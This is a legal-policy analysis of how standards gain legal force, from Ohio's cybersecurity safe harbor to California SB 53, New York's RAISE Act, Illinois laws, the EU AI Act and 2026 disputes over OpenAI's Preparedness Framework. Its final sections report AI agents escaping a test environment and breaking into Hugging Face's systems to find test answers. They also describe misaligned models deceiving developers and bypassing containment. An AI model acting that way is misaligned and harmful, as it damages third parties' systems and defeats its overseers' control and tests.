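Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business can defend itself against a claim that poor security led to a data breach by proving that it had a suitable security program. The business must have a written program and follow it, and the program must "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Whether a program is suitable depends partly on the size of the business, how sensitive its data is and what it can afford. When NIST revises its framework, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

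The defense in Ohio's law covers tort claims such as negligence, but not claims for breach of contract. The law doesn't require businesses to use a framework, and nobody can sue a business under it for not having one. A claimant in an ordinary negligence case could still cite NIST's framework against a business as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

Proving conformity may be difficult because, as the law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) pointed out, NIST and several of the other listed organizations have no standard certification process. A business might therefore have to go through a long dispute between experts to establish the defense, which was meant to avoid such disputes. Unlike Washington, Ohio requires a business that relies on PCI DSS to conform to one of the other listed frameworks too.

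NIST's framework has four "implementation tiers," from "Partial" to "Adaptive," that describe how thoroughly an organization manages security risks. Ohio's safe harbor gives legal effect to the framework but doesn't mention the tiers. A business doesn't qualify by reaching Tier 3 or lose the defense by being at Tier 1, though a poorly run program would struggle to meet the other conditions.

### Guidelines in malpractice suits

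Medical societies and health agencies write clinical practice guidelines, which recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition. These groups commonly warn that a guideline is not a standard of care, partly because patients differ. American courts generally agree that a guideline doesn't settle a malpractice case, and an expert usually has to explain whether it reflects what competent doctors do.

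*Practice Guidelines and Malpractice Litigation* (Hyams, Brandenburg and colleagues, 1995) reviewed 259 malpractice claims from two insurance companies. Guidelines played a significant part in only 17, or about 7%. Patients used them to show negligence in 12 of these, and doctors used them as a defense in four.

These figures probably understate how much guidelines protect doctors. A patient whose doctor followed the guideline may never find a lawyer willing to sue, so the case wouldn't appear among the claims. Hyams and colleagues surveyed patients' lawyers, and about a quarter said that a guideline had influenced a decision not to take a case. The study is also 30 years old, and doctors now have many more guidelines.

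In 1992, Maine began a program that explicitly let doctors in four specialties sign up to use compliance with certain guidelines as a legal defense. Patients couldn't use those guidelines against them. Doctors rarely invoked the defense before the program ended. Even a generous safe harbor may have little effect in court if few cases depend on the standard.

### Two scales the law mostly left alone

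NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s to grade how close a technology is to being usable. The current scale has nine levels, from basic research to systems that have worked in real missions. Governments use it in spending decisions. Since 2006, US law has required an official to certify that the technology in a major weapons program "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment" before full development begins. This wording closely matches NASA's description of level 6, though the law does not give the number. The European Union uses the levels to specify what kind of work it will fund.

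This gives readiness levels some legal meaning, but they have very little to do with blame. A manufacturer isn't liable for an accident just because its part was at level 5, and reaching level 9 is no defense if the part was badly made.

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a 1978 study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles. It runs from a person doing everything to a computer that decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person about it. Researchers have cited the scale for decades, but it doesn't seem to have become the basis of any notable statute or court decision. In 2016, when EU lawmakers gave people rights over important decisions made "solely" by automated means, they wrote their own phrase instead of using the scale.

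SAE's levels are a useful comparison because they too describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The main difference seems to be that states already regulated who could drive on public roads and needed a way to decide which automated cars required a permit, whereas nobody needed a permit for automation in general. The scales for AI agents are in much the same position as Sheridan and Verplank's, and that may not change unless governments begin to license agents.

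### What the adopted standards have in common

| Standard | Authors' position on legal use | Who gave it legal effect, and how | Time taken | Effect on the regulated party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC biosafety manual (1984) | Advisory | Cambridge, through permits; federal regulators, as something to consider | 21 years to the federal rule of 2005 | Used against it |
| NIH guidelines (1976) | Binding on institutions that take NIH funds | NIH, through grants; Cambridge, by ordinance | Immediate for grants; under a year in Cambridge | Used against it |
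| DSM (1952) | Diagnoses may not fit legal questions | Courts, as evidence; legislatures, as a definition | 13 years to the Nevada ruling; one year for PTSD | Both, depending on the case |
| PCI DSS (2004) | Local law prevails in a conflict | Card companies, by contract; Minnesota, Nevada and Washington, by statute | 3 to 6 years for the statutes | Both |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework (2014) | Voluntary | The president, by order; Ohio, by safe harbor | 3 years for agencies; under 5 in Ohio | Binds agencies; mainly protects businesses in Ohio |
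| Clinical guidelines (various dates) | Usually not a standard of care | Courts, through experts; Maine, by safe harbor | Varies | Both, more often against doctors in the 1995 study |
| Technology readiness levels (1970s) | A measure of maturity | Congress and the EU, in purchasing and funding | About 30 years in US law | Affects funding, not fault |
| Sheridan and Verplank's scale (1978) | A description of shared work | No notable adopter | None | None |

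Disclaimers did little to prevent legal use, because a legislature can refer to a document regardless of what its writers meant it to do. CDC called its manual advisory, but Cambridge enforced it. The psychiatrists included a warning with theirs, and lawyers argued about the warning too.

Standards were adopted fastest where someone already had power over those who had to comply. NIH could immediately attach conditions to its funding, and card companies could refuse to deal with noncompliant shops. Legislatures took longer, and usually acted because they needed something the standard already supplied. Louisiana needed a test for mental injuries, and Nevada needed card security rules that it could keep up to date.

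The content of a standard also affected its use. The DSM and the readiness levels are mainly descriptions, and lawmakers used them to decide who or what a rule covered. PCI DSS and the NIH guidelines contain instructions, so authorities could punish businesses and laboratories for not following them. The distinction isn't perfect, because a description can still have serious consequences. In 2009, for example, a federal court in Maryland applied the DSM's criteria for intellectual disability and ruled that the government couldn't seek a defendant's execution.

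Whether a standard protected the people it regulated depended mostly on how it acquired legal force. A grant condition gives the funder a way to punish violations, and NIH had no reason to also offer laboratories immunity from lawsuits. A statute could both impose liability and protect against it. Washington's gave banks a new claim against careless retailers but let retailers avoid that liability by becoming certified. In court, a guideline could help either side, depending on whether the doctor had followed it.

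### How far the comparison reaches

We can't estimate from these cases how likely AI tiers are to acquire legal force. Most of them are famous because courts or legislatures took them up, while thousands of other standards never entered the law. The examples include two scales that mostly stayed out of the law, but we can't estimate from them how common that outcome is. Nearly all the examples are also American, and countries that rely less on private lawsuits may use standards differently.

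If lawmakers adopt a capability tier, they will probably use it to decide which models or developers a rule covers, as they did with the DSM and SAE's levels. The promises attached to a tier are more like the requirements in PCI DSS, because a company can break them. A court or regulator judging a developer's conduct would therefore find the promises more useful than the tier.

AI developers also differ from most of the businesses and professionals in these cases because they write the standards they follow. Every shop in Nevada has to meet the same version of PCI DSS, and no shop can rewrite it after a bad assessment. A law that only required developers to follow their own frameworks would hold them to different standards, and the most cautious developer would have to meet the most requirements.

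Ohio's approach reduces this problem because a business writes its own security program, but the program has to conform to a framework that somebody else wrote. An AI law could do the same if a suitable outside framework existed. Kierans and colleagues propose strengthening NIST's AI framework for this purpose. They also suggest that a federal body certify developers' practices, and they see the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, as a model.

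A cap would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also move the risk to other people. When Washington exempts a certified retailer from liability, a bank may have to pay for replacement cards. If a certified AI developer caused a disaster with losses above its cap, the injured would bear the rest unless the government paid.

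## Laws that bind frontier developers to their own tiers

California requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modeled on it. Under all three laws, the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The laws don't give injured people a new right to compensation, which depends on other laws, most of which don't use tiers.

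### SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 uses training compute and revenue, not model capabilities, to determine which developers have duties under it. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

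The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, outside assessments and the response to safety incidents. It must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards based on those judgments.

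SB 53 calls for developers to connect capabilities to precautions, but it doesn't set either. Even the tiers are optional, since a developer could use a single cutoff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

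Developers still have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI promises certain safeguards for an upper-tier model in its SB 53 framework, for example, it breaks the law by leaving them out.

SB 53 also includes something like an autonomy level in its definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

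The attack on the bottling plant in the earlier example would probably fall outside this definition even if it had injured 60 workers, because a criminal was directing the model. The same attack would fall within it if an agent had planned and carried it out by itself. The outcome is less clear if a person had approved each step without reading it, like the clerk with 72 seconds per payment. A court would have to decide whether that oversight was "meaningful", and the agent's official autonomy level wouldn't determine the answer.

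### Misleading statements about risk

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

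A developer must meet both conditions to use this exception. Suppose it announces that a model falls below its top biology tier after running a test that its own staff had warned was too easy. Its executives may have sincerely believed the announcement, but the state could argue that their belief was unreasonable. California can therefore challenge a developer's self-classification without defining each tier itself.

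The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk may also cover documents that the duty to comply does not. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep separate documents for legal compliance, so they could argue that SB 53 doesn't require them to follow their voluntary frameworks. But the ban isn't limited to the legal documents, so a company that falsely described its current safeguards in a voluntary framework or a blog post could still break the law. It would be harder to show that a promise was misleading if the company meant to keep it and later changed its mind.

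### A fine of up to $1 million

A large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to misleading statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and the leading developers earn far more. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators dropped the audits, cut the penalty and added the good-faith exception in response to opponents' concerns.

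The total could still be large, depending on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't settle. If a developer promises continuous monitoring and switches it off for 90 days, a court could count one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million.

The Attorney General also has to find out about the violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the state. These employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them, and SB 53 doesn't expressly give any other private individual a right to sue. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, as a watchdog group did when it accused OpenAI of the first breach in early 2026.

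### "Industry best practice" and "due care"

California's SB 53 begins with findings that explain why the legislature acted but impose no duties. One finding is that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" writing, using and publishing frameworks "as an industry best practice". Another is that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

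A claimant in a negligence case could use the best-practice finding as evidence of custom. It would help most against a developer that had no framework, and much less against one that had a framework but lacked a particular safeguard, because the legislature didn't find that any particular safeguard was standard. Even in its finding about frameworks, the legislature complained that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient.

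The due-care finding makes it difficult for a developer to argue that the legislature considered AI risks and wanted only transparency from developers, because the legislature evidently expected them to take care as well as publish documents. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. So a developer that follows its framework perfectly has no automatic defense to a negligence claim.

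### When the developer writes the rule

SB 53 requires developers to choose their own safety measures, publish them and follow them, whereas most safety laws specify the measures. This makes some sense, because developers know their models better than legislators do and tests go out of date quickly. Since 2023, Anthropic has changed what "ASL" means and dropped its plan for numbered future levels. A statute that had copied the original levels would now require developers to follow a scheme that Anthropic has abandoned.

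The drawback is that the same conduct can be legal for one company and illegal for another. Two developers might release equally dangerous models with filters but no account monitoring. If one had promised both safeguards and the other had promised "appropriate protections", California could fine the first for leaving out the monitoring but would have trouble proving that the second had broken its promise. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, as negligence claims can.

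Developers can also change their frameworks without the state's permission. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a requirement on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the change and its justification on July 1. The Attorney General might argue that the published version still applied on June 2, since SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework they follow. The developer would reply that the law expressly allows the delay.

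Public criticism and the duty to justify changes may discourage the most blatant revisions, but they won't ensure that a framework is adequate, and SB 53 gives no official the power to reject an inadequate one. A developer that has promised very little can therefore comply with the law and still be reckless.

### New York's and Illinois's versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and on March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced most of it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6. Both laws use California's compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

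| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
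| Private suits over violations | No express ban; only the Attorney General can seek the fine | The Act creates no right to sue | The Act creates no right to sue |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. That seems right for the paperwork, but each developer still chooses its own precautions.

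New York requires a little more precision than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, including ones that require more reporting. That could make a framework consisting mostly of "appropriate measures" harder to defend.

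Under an unusual clause in the New York law, a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor", such as a careless deployer or a criminal user, may be responsible for a catastrophe. The argument may fail, but the clause shows that the legislature didn't intend a developer's duties under the Act to make it answerable for every harm that follows.

### What the Illinois audit checks

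The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and why. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

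The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out the requirements and given them the power to do so. This tests role-responsibility in Hart's sense. A company that put safeguards under a junior employee with no authority to delay a release would presumably do badly, even if every role on its organization chart were filled.

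Anthropic already pays for a similar outside review of its own procedures. The Illinois audit is legally required, produces a published report and carries a penalty if skipped, but it is still an audit of compliance. If a developer promises weak safeguards and installs them all, the auditor can report full compliance without deciding whether stronger ones were necessary.

Good auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

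### Can an injured person use these laws?

When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he described the alternative as letting a few actors "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald. But the law sends the fines to a fund for the Attorney General's office, and an injured person can't sue under it. An injured person can't sue under New York's law either. California's law is less explicit. It reserves the civil penalty for the Attorney General but doesn't rule out private suits in general, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out.

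The difference could matter in a negligence case. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as proof or evidence of carelessness, even if the statute doesn't let victims sue. California law creates a presumption of negligence if the breach caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among those it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

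If a court applied this rule to SB 53, a developer's own framework could become the standard of care. Suppose a developer skips a safeguard its framework requires, and an unsupervised agent causes an explosion that kills 60 people. The victims' families could argue that the developer broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of disaster. They would not have to persuade a jury that the framework reflected reasonable care, but they would still have to prove that the safeguard would have prevented the explosion.

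The worker injured at the bottling plant would have a weaker argument, because SB 53 is about catastrophes and she was the only person hurt. In New York and Illinois, developers would also argue that private claimants shouldn't get around the limits on suits by presenting their claims as negligence. Claimants would reply that both laws preserve existing remedies. Courts haven't settled the question.

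States can also use other laws. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta still alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies", so a company's safety rules can count against it under much older laws.

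### The shield Illinois didn't adopt

While Illinois was considering SB 315, its Senate also had SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. This bill would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by the criminal conduct of a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

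Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would have protected developers that were merely careless. The protection would have applied only if the harm reached 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. If a careless developer's model had seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, the victims could have sued for negligence, but with 100 injured, none of them could have.

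The conditions were weak too. A developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so it might have kept the shield even if it had switched off its monitoring a month after release. The protocol could include tiers, but only with an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do if a model reached them. The developer could skip the new documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or letting a US agency evaluate its models.

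OpenAI supported SB 3444. A spokesperson argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported a different Illinois bill on public safety plans and child protection. OpenAI later disavowed SB 3444.

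Anthropic's phrase slightly overstated the bill, which would not have shielded developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. But the company's basic objection was sound. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores fault for highly dangerous activities. SB 3444 would have made liability for the worst disasters depend on fault. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

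The best argument for some kind of liability shield is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any developer, and fear of this might keep useful models off the market. The Price-Anderson Act responded to a similar worry about nuclear power, but it combined a cap on liability with insurance and pooled funds to compensate victims. SB 3444 had no such fund, so people injured by a careless developer's mistake would have borne the cost themselves unless they could recover it from someone else.

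The bill never passed. On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists no later action.

### The EU's threshold and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the strictest European rules for general-purpose models but isn't a frontier model in California. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it does pose such risk.

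Once a model crosses the threshold, the company responsible for it, which the Act calls its provider, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's $1 million.

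The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show they are meeting their duties. The Code calls for them to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, unless tiers aren't suitable for a particular risk. They must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

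European developers still write their own tiers, but they have less freedom than under SB 53. The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk, not only to follow a document about it. If a company set its tiers so high that no model could reach them, the Commission could find that the company had failed to manage the risk, even if it had done everything it promised.

The Code's "systemic risk responsibility allocation" commitment also requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. They must assign people to oversee the risk, manage it day to day, support and monitor that work, and provide independent assurance that it is adequate. They must also give these people enough money, staff and authority.

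This assigns responsibility more directly than anything else in these schemes, but only within one company. It helps the Commission find out which executive should have acted on a warning. It doesn't divide responsibility between the company and its customers, or establish whom an injured person should sue.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A separate European rule moves duties from one company to another. Commission guidelines treat a business that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take on a provider's duties for the result only if it used more than 10²⁵ operations of its own.

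Very few deployers will come close to that threshold. The rule is clear for businesses, but computing power only roughly measures how much a modification changes the danger. A small amount of extra training can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a company that did this could stay below the threshold. The Commission has acknowledged that it may need to revise its approach as the technology changes.

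California has no similar fraction. Under SB 53, a company seems to become a frontier developer only through computing power it uses itself, so the bank would be even less likely to qualify.

### Laws that decide who pays

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, regardless of any compute threshold or capability tier. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer too. A firm that retrains a model to give advice on drug doses could therefore have to compensate a patient poisoned by following that advice, even if the retraining used far too little computing power to make the firm the model's provider under the AI Act.

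If a defective model makes a finished product defective, the injured person may be able to claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the product's manufacturer. The two companies can then dispute how to split it. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes the victim, so a cap like the one in OpenAI's business terms would have no effect on such a claim.

The Directive lets only people, not companies, claim compensation, mainly for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The wholesaler whose agent sent $2 million to a fraudster could not claim under it.

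A developer's safety failures can make a claim easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Breaking a promise in a voluntary framework doesn't trigger this presumption. The AI Act's duties are mandatory, but courts will have to decide whether those on systemic risk count as product safety requirements for this purpose.

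California's AB 316, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. This rule applies to deployers as well as developers.

AB 316 doesn't decide which defendant should pay. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so an agent's autonomy can still be used as evidence. The user of an agent with no approval step can't use "The agent did it by itself" as a defense, but can argue that there was no way to foresee or stop the mistake. The developer might reply that the user chose to run the agent without an approval step. The court has to look at what each of them did, as it does under New York's clause about other responsible parties.

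The Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, would go further. It would treat a deployer as a developer for liability purposes if the deployer made a material and substantial change to an AI product, or if it intentionally misused the product contrary to an express warranty and that misuse caused the harm. This is closer to the European approach than to SB 53, because liability would depend on what a company did to the product instead of the tier assigned to it.

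### Duty, breach and payment

| Provision | Does a tier or threshold trigger a duty? | Does it define a breach? | Does it decide who pays injured people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes. Compute and revenue trigger the legal duties, and the developer's own tiers trigger the safeguards it promised | Yes, if the developer departs from its framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in the same way, with an annual audit | Yes, including a failure to hold the audit | No |
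| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | No. Compute or training cost determined who could seek the shield | No. Missing the conditions only cost a developer the shield | Yes, by protecting some developers from paying |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes. Compute creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Code uses tiers to guide decisions | Partly. The Act sets the duties, and the Code helps show compliance | No |
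| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No. The test is whether the product was defective | Yes, usually the manufacturer |
| California AB 316 | No | No | No, but it removes one defense |

None of the laws in force makes a developer liable to a victim simply because its model reached a high tier. SB 53 would come closest if courts presumed negligence when a developer violated its own framework, but even then liability would depend more on the breach than on the tier.

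### Federal proposals

Congress could still change much of this. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products and let the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and individuals sue both developers and deployers. The bill would give injured people a federal claim, which the three state laws don't provide, without using a capability tier.

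President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements, and an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Illinois would let a developer comply with a federal framework instead of the state's own rules once the state had approved that framework as equivalent. Latham & Watkins suggest that a future federal framework could satisfy the Illinois requirements if it included audits. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting, so a developer that met a federal reporting standard would still have to follow its own framework there, unless Congress overrode the state law.

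## How tiers figured in the disputes and incidents of 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation depended on one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the resulting dispute is probably the clearest public one so far about what a capability tier obliges a developer to do.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed clause

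On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But according to the safety report for the release, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but couldn't rule it out, because the model had reached the warning level on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one of them it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for the previous Codex model.

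When OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally at large scale, the framework calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" in addition to the usual High requirements on security and misuse. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers don't want, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. If it is also skilled at hacking, it might get past the controls meant to contain it.

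The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken both its framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy and so didn't require the safeguards.

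### Which reading is better?

The Midas Project and OpenAI could both cite the same row of the table. In the column describing the risk, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its controls could endanger its other safety work "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, requires misalignment safeguards without that condition. The Midas Project reads the first column as an explanation of the concern and the requirement as covering every model rated High, while OpenAI reads the first column as limiting the requirement to models that also have long-range autonomy.

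OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a precaution against a danger that requires two abilities may be unnecessary for a model with only one. But a company might want the precaution as soon as it detects the first ability, particularly if it has no good way to detect the second.

The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy also counts against OpenAI. It already lists a response for models that have this ability and are High in any category, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards. The cybersecurity row would therefore add very little if it applied only to models with both abilities, and lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives each clause some effect. OpenAI could answer that the autonomy entry lists the report only as a "potential response", and that the cybersecurity row makes it a requirement.

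The doubt about the wording predates the dispute. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. An outsider with no stake in GPT-5.3-Codex had therefore read the clause as the Midas Project later did, though without complete confidence.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it intended, but nobody outside the company could have learned its intent from the requirement itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI could have changed its plan before the release instead of explaining it afterward. The timing could also matter under SB 53, whose good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements about compliance. A sincere misreading would therefore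 be a defense to a charge of misstating compliance, but not to a charge of failing to comply.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

OpenAI could lose the argument even if its reading is accepted. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes.

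The evidence was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had been among the experts who judged that the model lacked the ability.

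OpenAI's change in the standard of proof looks hard to defend. It applied the higher tier for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that tier out, but it treated the autonomy ability as absent because it had no evidence of it yet. If OpenAI had used the first standard for both, the safeguards would probably have been required. OpenAI could point out that its framework classes autonomy as a research topic and doesn't yet set a tier for it, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

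If the clause did apply, OpenAI had more or less conceded that it had not complied. The company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring didn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan.

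A similar accusation would be harder to make now because the separate framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the California law does not attach misalignment safeguards to its equivalent of High. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" safety mitigations.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had built the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, and on a more capable unreleased model.

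This time outsiders thought the models might have reached Critical, the top tier, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network to this effect. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the tier, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers.

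A model can meet the definition of Critical in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston conceded that this wording left room for dispute. One intrusion could hardly show that a model meets this criterion. The second is to devise and carry out a novel strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal. This fits the incident better, but whether the model met it depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was novel.

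In its August 7 announcement about Astra, OpenAI said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, and that Astra had played no part in the intrusion. It did not name the other unreleased model. By then, OpenAI had already taken some of the steps a Critical finding would have required, apparently without first settling the model's tier. Its August 18 account said that it suspended some work with frontier models immediately after the incident and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

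The incident also revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. Johnston asked "Where are the safeguards now" after the company's agents had reportedly worked by themselves for days.

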